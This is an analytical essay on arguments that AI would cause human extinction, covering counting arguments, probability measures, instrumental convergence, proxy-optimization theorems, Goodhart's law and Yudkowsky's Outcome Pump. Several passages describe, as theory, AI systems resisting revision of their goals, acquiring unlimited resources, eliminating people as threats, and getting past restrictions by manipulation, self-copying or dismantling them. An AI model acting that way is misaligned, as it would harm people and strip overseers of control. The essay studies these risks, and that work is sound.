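Another reader in the same discussion suggested fixing this by keeping only the possibilities in which humans have survived until now. This is sensible, but it isn't enough if the weighting is otherwise uniform. Goldstein quotes an argument by Richard Feynman that explains why. If the order around us had arisen by chance out of equilibrium, there should be no more of it than necessary. Having read about Napoleon in one book, we would have no reason to expect a second book to agree, or to expect more dinosaur bones where nobody has dug. But the books do agree and the bones are there, so Feynman thought physics needed the extra assumption that the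 universe used to be more ordered than it is now.

The uniform measure also can't show that AI adds to the danger. It gives human survival next year a probability near zero whether or not anyone builds a powerful AI, but an argument that AI is dangerous has to show that survival is less likely if someone does.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the counting argument to a creationist one. Some creationists calculate that a working protein has a chance of 1 in 10⁷⁷ or less of forming at random, and conclude that evolution is impossible. But evolution modifies proteins that already work, in small steps, rather than assembling each one from scratch. The human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so getting one from the other is much easier than the calculation implies.

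Gyges also mentions a civil engineer, who can tell whether a bridge will hold without listing every possible arrangement of steel and concrete. Bridges raise another problem for the four-step argument. Under the uniform measure, the futures with a particular bridge in a particular place are an extraordinarily small target. Engineers regularly hit such targets and people survive, which contradicts the claim that small targets almost never leave room for people.

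A defender of the counting argument can answer that engineers care about people, so their real target does refer to people. That answer doesn't apply to beavers. A beaver dam is also a very unusual arrangement of matter, and people live safely near beaver dams even though no beaver is trying to keep humans alive.

A toy world helps to show what is going on. Suppose the world consists of 1,000 coins, and people are alive only if ten of them all show heads, which they do at the moment. Some process now sets 100 *other* coins to an exact pattern. Under the uniform measure this is 100 bits of optimization, and only 1 in 1,024 of the arrangements that fit the target have people in them. What actually happens depends on how the process treats the rest of the coins:

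- If it leaves them alone, people certainly survive.
- If it tosses all of them along the way, people survive with probability 1/1,024.
- If its pattern is easier to maintain when one of the ten shows tails, and it turns that coin over, people certainly die.

The count gives the right probability only when the process randomizes everything its target doesn't specify. So the uniform measure can't support premise 1 as a forecast unless someone shows that a powerful AI would behave like that. Defenders have reasons to expect an AI to disturb nearly everything, mainly that it would have a use for the matter and energy. Those reasons are about the AI's behavior, and they would be just as strong if half of all arrangements contained people.

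### Whether almost any measure would do

Defenders have a reply that doesn't rely on the uniform measure. In the comments on the 2026 post, one reader argued that the chord problem only shifts the question from the possibilities to the ways of weighting them. Almost none of the ways to spread our uncertainty over the possibilities, the reader argued, give a large share to minds that value human happiness, and those that do need very specific information built in. By the same reasoning, almost any measure of outcomes that wasn't designed around humans would make human survival rare.

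The post's author responded that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and so has the same weakness. A calculation supports the author. Suppose there are N possible outcomes and people are alive in exactly one of them. A measure divides a total weight of 1 among the N outcomes, and suppose we treat every division as equally likely. Then:

**share of measures that give survival less than 1% = 1 − 0.99^(N − 1)**

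Only 1% of measures make survival that unlikely if the list has two outcomes, but 99.996% do if it has 1,000. The claim that "almost any measure" makes survival rare therefore depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, which was the original problem.

The reply is stronger if it is about information rather than the number of measures. A short rule for weighting outcomes, written by someone who knew nothing about the Earth, would be unlikely to favor people. This seems right, but we do know something about the Earth. The default measure applies the laws of physics to the present state of the world. It doesn't single out people, but it still makes them likely to be alive next year because they are alive now.

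Gyges describes something similar in computer science. Under the No Free Lunch theorems, any two optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Researchers later proved that some methods outperform others if simpler problems get more weight, even when the weighting isn't designed to favor a particular method.

A defender of equal weighting can still object that the default measure describes a world without the AI's steering, whereas the question is what the AI would do. That is a good objection to using the default measure as the final answer, but it doesn't justify weighting outcomes equally. *Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* points out that an optimizer's target looks small only to someone who ignores the optimizer. Once the probabilities reflect what the optimizer is aiming at, its target becomes likely. Whether people survive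 then depends on what the target is and how the optimizer pursues it.

The 2026 post gives an example from biology. Of all the possible organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse that DNA could produce, hardly any would have legs, and most might be little more than blobs of brain. Yet legs are common among the intelligent animals that evolution produced. The author thinks nobody really knows how hard it would be to create a selection process that favors "don't kill us" as reliably as evolution favored legs. The example shows that a process can regularly produce a trait that is rare among the possible outcomes, but it gives no reason to think that AI training would do so for "don't kill us".

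### How much a weak prior should count

The reader who defended counting also claimed, more modestly, that a poor starting estimate is still some evidence. For example, a growing mole is more worrying than one that isn't growing, and a doctor should check it, even though it may turn out to be harmless. The post's author agreed that counts are worth something, but less so the further they are from how developers train AI systems.

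The reader added a bet to show that nobody can avoid having a probability. Suppose someone will pay you a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone, and you will pay them one cent if it does. (Assume you would be safe elsewhere either way.) Refusing seems absurd, and accepting implies some estimate of the odds. This fairly answers anyone who says no numbers are possible. But the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of survival is above about 1 in 100 billion. Under the uniform measure, the chance is far lower, so a person who accepts the bet doesn't believe the uniform measure.

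Norton (2012) argues in *Cosmic Confusions* that assigning probabilities can blur the difference between having no evidence for a claim and having evidence against it. If there are a trillion possible outcomes without people and one with people, and no evidence for or against any of them, equal weights turn this lack of evidence into near certainty that one of the trillion will occur. Norton calls such a step the inductive disjunctive fallacy and blames it on using probability to represent neutral evidence. One can keep using probabilities, as most researchers in this debate do, and still accept that a number obtained this way shouldn't inspire much confidence.

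A starting estimate that deserves little confidence can still have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose researchers find evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if people are going to survive as if they aren't. Someone who started with a 1/2 chance of survival should now put it at about 99.9%, while someone who started at 1 in 10³⁰ should move only to 1 in 10²⁷. If the count of outcomes is only weak evidence, as its more careful defenders say, it should shift an estimate a little, not set a starting point that no realistic evidence would overcome. The reader who proposed the bet seems to treat the count as weak evidence. That reader started from an astronomically small chance that a random neural network would be friendly, then allowed for training and arrived at perhaps 50%. The numbers were explicitly made up, but the reader also said that almost all the work is in figuring out how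 training changes the odds.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* doubts that evidence can bring people's estimates of the risk into agreement. Another year without a catastrophe is about equally likely under a theory that predicts doom and one that predicts safety, so it barely changes anyone's mind. New evidence may even push people further apart. If an AI finds many software vulnerabilities, one person may conclude that capabilities are outrunning control, while another may expect the warning to prompt governments to act. If the paper is right, estimates of the risk would mostly reflect the framework each person started with, including both optimistic estimates and those based on counting outcomes.

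The post probably understates how much the evidence can tell us. It acknowledges that scientists can estimate the risk of an extinction-level asteroid without having observed such an impact, because they agree about how orbits work and keep collecting relevant data. Researchers have no comparable agreement about AI yet, but theories that predict different outcomes often also make different predictions that can be checked much sooner, such as whether a trained system acquires resources it doesn't need or leaves alone things its task doesn't mention.

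## The case that maximizing, not volume, crowds humans out

Some researchers expect human extinction without relying on premise 1, the claim that living humans are rare among possible outcomes. They think an AI is dangerous if it tries to get as much of something as possible and needs the matter, energy and space that people need to survive.

### Resources as a means to almost any goal

Omohundro (2007) gives an early version of this view in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He expects sufficiently advanced systems of any design to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification, and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies drives and thinks they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

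Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into a thesis he calls *instrumental convergence*. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His examples are self-preservation, stable goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom prefers not to call these "drives". People file tax returns without feeling a drive to, and an AI might likewise collect resources simply because it had worked out that they were useful.

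Bostrom argues that an AI without rivals would often have reason to keep acquiring resources after it had enough computers to run its own mind, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose and acquiring more would take very little effort. Once an AI could build a spacecraft that copies itself, it could settle much of the universe by launching just one. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend it or to calculate how to run it better. Bostrom concludes that an AI with a goal such as calculating digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. He adds in a footnote that people could be both resources and threats.

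He also gives exceptions. An agent that can't easily gather or use resources may not try to acquire them, and one with equally powerful rivals may find that they have already taken everything. An AI might serve people if that were the best way to achieve its goals, but it would stop once it expected to do better without them. The phrase "wide range of final goals" doesn't specify how wide the range is. Other researchers have studied this by drawing goals at random.

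### What happens to things a goal leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a related danger in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He writes that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

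The word *often* matters in Russell's claim, because leaving a variable out of an objective doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to change it. An AI that wants a warm room, for example, has no reason to repaint the walls. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a forum post, questions whether Russell's claim is obvious, using the example of an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods produce 10 widgets, efficient ones 15 and innovative ones 30. Dominating the world's widget industry produces 10,000, and taking over the world produces 10⁶⁰. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible would take over the world, but one that wants 15 could apparently just use the efficient methods.

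### Dividing a budget

A simple example shows how much depends on the form of the goal. Suppose an AI controls 100 units of some resource. It can spend them on p, which its objective counts, or leave them for h, which people need. Here is what different goals lead to:

| The AI's goal | Units for p | Units for h |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize p | 100 | 0 |
| Maximize 0.999 log p + 0.001 log h | 99.9 | 0.1 |
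| Maximize 0.999p + 0.001h | 100 | 0 |
| Reach p = 30 | 30 | anything up to 70 |

The middle two goals both give h a weight of w = 0.001, but only the one with logarithms leaves anything for h. With logarithms, each further unit taken from h lowers the score more than the one before, so the AI stops when moving a little more of the budget to p would gain nothing. This happens when (1 − w)/p = w/h. Since p and h add up to 100, h = 100w, or 0.1. Without logarithms, a unit of p always adds 0.999 to the score and a unit of h always adds 0.001, so the AI puts the whole budget into p, as it would for any w below 1/2.

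The linear goal leaves people nothing even though it mentions what they need, and the goal of reaching p = 30 may leave them plenty without mentioning them. This is a problem for premise 3, which assumes that what matters is whether a target mentions humans.

The size of the target doesn't explain the difference either. Suppose the AI must allocate all 100 units without splitting any, so there are 101 ways to divide the budget. Only one of them gives p = 100, and only one gives p = 30. If all divisions are weighted equally, reaching either target takes 6.7 bits of optimization power, yet people get nothing at p = 100 and 70 units at p = 30.

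The conflict also arises only if both uses draw on the same resource. If 20 of the 100 units were useless for making p, an AI that maximized p would have no reason to take those 20. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy with a world of red cubes, but they become rivals if there may not be enough energy for both projects.

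### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general version of this. They describe the world by L attributes, one for each thing a human cares about. The human's utility, U, rises with every attribute. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

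The human can't list all L attributes, so they give the AI a proxy objective that covers only J of them. The proxy rises with each attribute it covers. The AI then changes the world gradually, pushing the proxy as high as the constraint permits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, making it possible to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled. If the number of people alive were an omitted attribute, its minimum would be zero.

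Pushing an attribute to its floor isn't always a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Their utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose no attribute can go below zero and the system maximizes only revenue plus engagement. It ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The designers lose a lot, but they still get about 70% of the best possible total.

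Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for any level of utility, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. (Formally, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every u, where C is the constraint.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum value. Optimizing any fixed proxy that omits even one attribute then eventually pushes utility below any given level.

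The first condition can be met by diminishing returns: as an attribute grows, each further unit must add less utility relative to what it uses up, with the ratio falling toward zero. The proof also assumes that utility and the constraint are each sums of separate terms for the attributes, and that another unit of an attribute never uses up close to nothing. The first trades an AI makes between diversity and revenue might then benefit everyone. Later trades lose more utility than they gain, but the AI keeps making them because the proxy doesn't count the loss.

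Nothing in these proofs requires weighing outcomes or asking what share of them are good. They rely instead on two strong assumptions about the goal and the world:

- **The proxy always favors more.** A goal that is fully satisfied at p = 30 doesn't meet this condition, so the theorems don't apply to it.
- **Everything competes for the same room.** This excludes resources that only people can use. It also excludes cases in which more of an omitted attribute makes more of a counted one possible, such as healthy workers who keep a factory running.

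Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the problem. If the AI has to keep every omitted attribute at its present level, and the proxy is otherwise accurate, any increase in the proxy is a real gain for the human. This is hard to arrange, because designers would have to protect attributes they failed to list. Alternatively, the human could keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works in their model if the AI doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the human can react. The AI also has to let the human make the revisions. Bostrom's thesis suggests that a capable AI might resist them, since an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if those goals don't change.

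### Goals that are only slightly wrong

Making sure an AI's goal covers everything people care about isn't enough if the goal weighs those things differently than people do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves this using states in which one can't have more of any attribute without giving up some of another. If people would hate even one of these states, there is a goal that values every attribute people value and still leads a maximizer to that state.

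In the paper's example, an AI runs a restaurant, and its goal includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It could still spend the whole budget on cheap ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The linear goal in the budget example fails in the same way when w is below 1/2.

A second result in the paper is about goals that match human values almost everywhere. If the value of each possible state is its height in a landscape, the states people like best are the highest points. Adding a very tall, thin spike at the state people like least makes that state the highest point instead. The new landscape can match the original as closely as one likes over almost the whole space, but a sufficiently powerful maximizer will head for the spike. As in the earlier example with ten arrangements, people could do well in almost every possible state and still be in danger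 from a maximizer.

These theorems show that such goals exist, but not that training would produce them. The paper acknowledges this and describes its spiked goal as "not particularly natural". Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the goals an AI might have. One option is to give simpler goals more weight, since trained models tend to favor simple functions. But a goal's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and changing the language can make a particular goal's probability as large or as small as one likes. Choosing a measure is therefore a problem for goals as well as for outcomes.

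*Goodhart's law* is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Work on the law helps show when an error in a goal becomes harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the true goal is extremely large. If the measure is the true goal plus an independent error, and the goal and the error follow the same bell curve, then on average half of any improvement in the measure is real. If huge errors are much more common than huge successes, the options with the very best scores mostly owe them to errors.

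El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which extreme values are more common for the goal than for the error and optimizing the measure remains useful. Heavily optimizing an imperfect measure is therefore not always disastrous.

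Small errors can still matter greatly if they make an AI value a means for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that are correct except for a small bonus in a state that is useful only as a step toward something else. Under certain conditions, an AI that maximizes its average reward never leaves that state. An AI that learned to value resources themselves might similarly keep collecting them after it had enough for any other purpose.

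### How much information a safe goal needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* estimates how much developers would have to tell an AI to make its goal safe. The paper contrasts two humanoid robots. One moves at random, so it probably falls over and stays there. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a randomly chosen scoring function, so it might rearrange the whole world. Neither robot has any information about what people want, but only the superintelligent one is likely to cause a catastrophe.

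The paper's main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about human preferences that a safe goal must contain:

**bits ≥ (1/a) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]**

Here v is the lowest average value that counts as safe, and u is roughly the average value that results from maximizing an arbitrary goal. The chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest on average, if it tried, is a. A small a raises the requirement because the goal has to identify many safe outcomes in case most of them are impossible.

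Suppose v is 0.5, u is 0.01 and a is one in a billion. The part in square brackets comes to about 2.3 bits, so the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is not much data for a computer. The paper reaches a prohibitive total by supposing that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe goal would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

But the formula counts only the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one completely. With v at 0.5, halving u adds about half a bit, so for the part in brackets to reach a terabyte, u would have to be about 1/2^(16 trillion). The paper explains this part of the formula by how rare safe outcomes are among all outcomes. Its prohibitive estimate therefore reintroduces something close to premise 1, which the robot example doesn't need.

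The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an AI that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. The paper acknowledges this limitation and extends the theorem to groups of outcomes that have the same value. It argues that the requirement would remain huge if the outcomes in a group were either all possible or all impossible. That assumption seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable AI could probably always find some outcome in which people go on living much as they do now, even if it couldn't bring about most specific ones. If all such outcomes counted as one group, *a* would be close to 1, and the minimum in the example above would fall to a few bits.

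### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Most of these theorems are about a loss of value, but *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) addresses extinction directly. It defines Extinction-level Goodhart's Law as the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it "to the extreme". The paper focuses on a weak version, which covers only the limit of unlimited optimization. This version leaves open whether anyone will build such an AI and how much optimization it would take to kill everyone.

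They set out a representative argument for the hypothesis, which runs as follows:

1. Any attempt to specify human values completely will be imperfect, because it is hard to define concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" in terms of fundamental physics.
2. Unless something constrains it, an AI with a misspecified goal has reason to disrupt its environment, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
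3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. People would also object to much milder disruption, which gives the AI a reason to get rid of them first.
4. Restrictions on what the AI may do will fail by default if it is powerful enough. It could manipulate people, copy itself, dismantle the restrictions, or do something that nobody foresaw.

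None of these steps involves the share of outcomes that contain people. The second step relies on instrumental convergence, and the fourth is why designers couldn't simply forbid the AI from harming anyone.

Kovarik and his co-authors don't try to decide whether the argument is right. They ask what a formal model would need in order to test it. Suppose someone claims that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't help to settle the question. In the same way, they argue, a model that could test the argument about AI has to meet several conditions:

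- People, happiness and harm are made up of more basic parts. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons labeled "help" and "harm" doesn't qualify.
- The AI can modify or dismantle virtually any part of its environment.
- Some of the possible outcomes represent human extinction.
- The AI has at least one realistic way around restrictions. For example, the model might contain other agents who respond flexibly, as human players do in the negotiation game Diplomacy but the simulated people in The Sims don't.

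Someone must also have chosen the model because it represents the problem reasonably accurately. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to find nearly optimal strategies in the model and show that they are nearly optimal.

By these standards, neither the budget example nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can test the hypothesis. In both, what people need is a basic quantity, and the AI has no restrictions to get around. They show how maximizing could leave people with nothing, but not that virtually any goal would do so in the real world.

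The real world has the features that these models lack, but nobody can work out the best strategy for achieving a goal there. Kovarik and colleagues note that each condition seems to make a model much more complicated. They are agnostic about the hypothesis, but conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the dynamics behind the risk even if it is real. If they are right about the methods, the lack of a convincing proof of the risk is only weak evidence that AI is safe.

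### Goals that are easy to satisfy or soon over

Grace objects that a maximizing AI would want to control everything only if it had certain kinds of goals. It might not if its goal were easy to satisfy or concerned only the near future. For example, someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in improving their chess. Grace adds that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so companies may have little reason to train AIs with very long-term goals.

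Bostrom argues that an AI may keep using resources even when its goal seems easy to satisfy. Suppose an AI wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count, then check again. Each check would raise the probability of success by less than the one before. But if the AI maximizes that probability, and no other action would raise it more, it has no reason to stop checking.

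*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* makes the same point about the AI that wants 15 widgets. One way to express this goal is to penalize the AI by the square of the distance from 15, so that producing v widgets scores −(v − 15)². The expected score is then:

**E[−(v − 15)²] = −variance of v − (average of v − 15)²**

An ordinary factory could get the average right, but accidents and supply problems would still make production vary. If the standard deviation were 2 widgets, the expected score would be −4. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.1 would raise the expected score to −0.01. The AI might do that by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers and removing people who could interfere. An AI can therefore exert an extremely unusual degree of control even when average production is ordinary.

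How far an AI would take this depends on whether it has to give anything up for the extra control, a condition Bostrom includes in his reply. Suppose the AI with the budget of 100 units wants to be sure of reaching p = 30. After it spends 30 units, there is a 1% chance that something has gone wrong, and every unit it spends on backups halves that chance. If the AI cares only about the probability of success, it spends all 70 remaining units on backups and leaves nothing for people.

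Now suppose the AI also values each untouched unit as much as a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of success. The 13th backup unit cuts the chance of failure by about 1.2 in a million, so the AI uses it. The 14th would cut it by only about 0.6 in a million, so the AI stops and leaves 57 units untouched. Bostrom's reply works for an AI that cares only about certainty, but it can fail if the AI has even a very weak competing preference.

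Bostrom argues that an AI would still expand even if it valued resources less the further in the future they were. It would discount what it gives up to launch another probe a hundred million years from now by the same factor as the benefits, so the launch would still look worthwhile. This argument works for an AI that discounts the future gradually, but not for one that stops caring at a fixed deadline. An AI that cares only about the next five minutes gains nothing from a probe that takes years to arrive. It would still have reason to seize whatever might help within those five minutes, and a more capable AI could do more in that time.

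Grace also questions whether advanced AIs would be maximizers. Finding the option that maximizes utility takes too much computation for any physical system, so every real agent falls short to some degree. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of "if this happens, do that" rules. It could reliably produce tidy houses without looking for new ways to do so or taking every opportunity to make a house tidier. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents.

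This doesn't show that every imperfect maximizer is safe, and Grace thinks humans already resemble maximizers closely enough to be alarming. Still, anyone who argues from maximizing has to show how close real AIs would come to it. Businesses want AIs that can work out how to achieve an objective, which pushes developers toward maximizers. But if maximizers tend to produce results their users don't want, customers have a reason to prefer systems that stop short of maximizing. Grace doesn't expect market pressure alone to produce a safe balance, because some of the harm would fall on people other than the customers.

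## How much steering puts humans at risk, measured from the present world

The risk of extinction is low under the default measure, which leaves out the AI's steering, but close to certain under the uniform measure. Anyone who uses the default measure to argue that humans are in danger therefore has to explain how steering would raise that risk, and by how much.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* defines a catastrophe relative to the present world. Its baseline, the "contemporary value", is the best result an agent could expect while knowing nothing about the world or people's wishes. This is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. Optimizing an arbitrary goal leads to a much lower value, and a catastrophe is any outcome whose value falls below a chosen threshold between the two. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid.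 If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as well as it does now. If it acts at random, it will probably fail to get a change to the code accepted.

### A cap on the risk

Let T be the event that the world ends up in the AI's target, and E the event that humans die out. P(E) is the probability of extinction under the default measure, and P(E|T) is that probability given that the world reaches the target. If T and E are independent, P(E|T) equals P(E), however small the target is. For example, a particular ticket might have a 1 in 300 million chance of winning tonight's lottery, which makes its winning a target of about 28 bits. Learning that the ticket had won would give nobody a reason to expect human extinction.

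Even if T and E aren't independent, there is a limit on how far the risk can rise. The extinction outcomes inside the target can't have more probability than all extinction outcomes together, so:

**P(E|T) = P(E and T) ÷ P(T) ≤ P(E) ÷ P(T) = 2ᵇ × P(E)**

Here b is the optimization power in bits, measured against the default. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the default risk of extinction over the relevant period is one in a million:

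| Optimization power | Highest possible risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.0001% |
| 5 bits | 0.003% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% |
| 15 bits | 3.3% |
| 20 bits | no cap |

Each bit doubles the cap. At 20 bits the formula gives slightly more than 1, so it no longer limits the risk. With a default risk of one in a thousand, this would happen at about 10 bits, and with one in a billion, at about 30.

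Losing the cap doesn't show that the risk is high. The lottery ticket example involves well over 20 bits of steering, and the risk is still one in a million. The risk rises all the way to the cap only if every outcome in which humans die out is also in the target. "Nobody dies of cancer in 2050" comes close to being such a target, because it would be true if everyone were already dead. How dangerous this target is depends on how likely it is to be met in other ways. If there is a one in a thousand chance that medicine will have eliminated cancer deaths by then, extinction makes up only about 0.1% of the probability inside the target. If that chance is one in a billion, extinction makes up 99.9% of it.

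The same relation holds for any target if one writes it in terms of odds:

**odds of extinction given T = default odds of extinction × P(T | E) ÷ P(T | not E)**

Steering raises the risk to the extent that the target is easier to reach in worlds where people die out. This formula doesn't include the share of all arrangements of matter that contain people.

The cap assumes that the process lands on outcomes inside its target in proportion to their default probabilities. An AI that deliberately picked the extinction outcomes within a 10-bit target would kill everyone, even though the table gives a cap of 0.1%.

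The result also depends on what counts as the default. If the default includes the work of engineers who already plan to finish a bridge next year, the finished bridge takes only a fraction of a bit. *Measuring Optimization Power* makes a similar point about effort by noting that a solution obvious to a person won't seem improbable to them, though a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows the default to be either what we expect if the agent doesn't act or what we expect if it takes some standard action. These two defaults could be very different for an AI that already runs a power grid, since switching it off might cause a blackout.

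### How much of the present gets overwritten

In the earlier example with 1,000 coins, the process set only coins that people didn't need. In a harsher version, the target can also include variables that people do need. Suppose the world consists of 100 yes/no variables, and humans stay alive only if ten particular variables keep their present values. A random target is a set of n variables chosen at random from the 100, each assigned a random value. The rest stay as they are.

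Each of the ten vital variables has an n/100 chance of being in the target, and if it is, the required value is wrong half the time. The share of targets that people can survive is therefore roughly (1 − n/200)¹⁰. The exact figures, which are slightly lower, are:

| Variables the target fixes | Targets compatible with survival |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 34% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 80 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

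The uniform measure gives 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%, in every row. That is far too low when the target fixes 20 variables, and about six times too low when it fixes 80. The uniform measure becomes accurate only when steering overwrites nearly everything carried over from the present.

People may depend on more than a tenth of what an AI could change. If 50 of the 100 variables were vital, a target that fixed 20 would leave people alive only about 0.3% of the time. The uniform measure would still be badly wrong, since it would put survival at about 1 in 10¹⁵, but people would almost certainly die. Side effects would also lower the odds of survival. With ten vital variables, if setting each of 20 variables also scrambled one other, 40 would end up with random values and the chance of survival would fall from 34% to 10%. A real AI's target also might not be random. In the budget example, the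 AI took what people needed because it had a use for it.

The number of bits is a poor guide to how much of the world changes. Suppose each variable has a one in a thousand chance of changing on its own. Requiring a variable to change then takes about 10 bits, while requiring it to stay the same takes almost none. A target that fixes 20 variables typically requires about ten of them to change, which takes about 100 bits under the default measure, and people still survive under about a third of such targets.

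The second law of thermodynamics prevents any AI from fixing every variable. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch that determines whether the world is saved, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position means putting one bit of entropy somewhere else, for example by radiating a photon of waste heat into space. This is still an improvement, because people care about the switch and not the photon. An optimizer moves disorder out of the variables it cares about and into *residual variables*, the ones it doesn't care about. If it had detailed preferences about everything, it would have nowhere to put the disorder and couldn't optimize at all.

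So some of the world must always stay outside the target. This may not help people, because an optimizer may use these residual variables as a dump instead of leaving them alone. If an AI's goal doesn't refer to people, then the air, the climate and people's bodies could all be residual variables.

The disorder that physics requires is small. Suppose building a Toyota Corolla meant setting one bit for each of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms. At room temperature, the minimum waste heat would be about 80 kilowatt-hours, around what it takes to charge a large electric car. Real factories waste far more. The danger from waste depends on how much the AI builds, how efficiently it works and where it puts the heat and debris. The size of its target doesn't determine any of these.

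### The Outcome Pump's odds

The Outcome Pump, the imaginary device from the burning building example, steers in a way that makes the arithmetic easy. It resets time with some probability that depends on the outcome. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky gives the case of a fair coin with a 99% chance of a reset on heads and a 1% chance on tails. The odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favor of tails. In general:

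**final probability of an outcome ∝ default probability × (1 − reset probability)**

The pump therefore starts from what would have happened anyway and shifts the odds. For a machine that dispenses money, Yudkowsky suggests a 99.999999% chance of a reset for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which makes $100 ten times as likely as $10 to avoid a reset.

Suppose the person in the wheelchair applies the same proportional rule to the distance between their mother and the building. Say there is a 10% chance that a fire crew carries her 50 meters away, and a one in a million chance that an explosion throws her 200 meters. The rule gives the explosion four times as much weight for its distance, but the rescue was 100,000 times as likely to begin with, so the rescue is still favored by 25,000 to 1. The explosion in Yudkowsky's story makes sense only if the weight rises much more steeply with distance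 than this, or if an explosion was already fairly likely.

Yudkowsky draws the much broader lesson that with such a device "no wish is safe" unless it includes all of human morality. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a comment years later, arguing that rescues from burning buildings are much more common than explosions that hurl people out of them, so only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe. If the wish is for the mother to be more than 100 meters away in 20 minutes, and the pump resets 99.9% of the futures in which she isn't, she probably lives. But no rescuer could get her that far in five seconds, so if the wish sets that deadline, nearly all of its probability comes from violent or bizarre events.

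The story also has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button. The pump resets almost every future in which the user presses it. Normally this would favor futures that the user is happy with. But after the explosion the user would certainly want to press it, so in most of the remaining futures they can't. In the story, a flaming beam falls on them first. The button has the same flaw as the wish about cancer, since the death of the person it protects would satisfy its condition.

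Other readers questioned Kwa's choice of distribution. One pointed out that the pump couldn't work in a fully deterministic universe, because every rerun would end the same way. It would have to rely on quantum randomness, so it would sample from whatever physics made possible, not from anyone's expectations. That reader guessed that the pump would favor outcomes that moved particles as little as possible, which might mean a small local change that set off an explosion but probably wouldn't mean firefighters arriving five minutes early. Another reader thought the smallest changes would be to the pump's own sensors, or to the brain of a firefighter or the mother, since small disturbances have large effects there. Kwa accepted that a person's own prior was the wrong distribution, but still expected the argument to work unless physics had already made the mother's death nearly certain.

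This disagreement can greatly change the estimated danger. Suppose one in ten people who make this wish have a fire crew close enough to help, but none of them know whether they do. For the person making the wish, a rescue has a 10% chance, so it should take only about 3 bits of steering. But the crew's location is already settled when they switch on the pump, and quantum randomness can do little to change it. The pump would save the mother in the one case out of ten where a crew is nearby, and in the other nine it would produce some much stranger event or break down. Someone who calculated the danger from their own uncertainty would have concluded that nearly everyone would be rescued.

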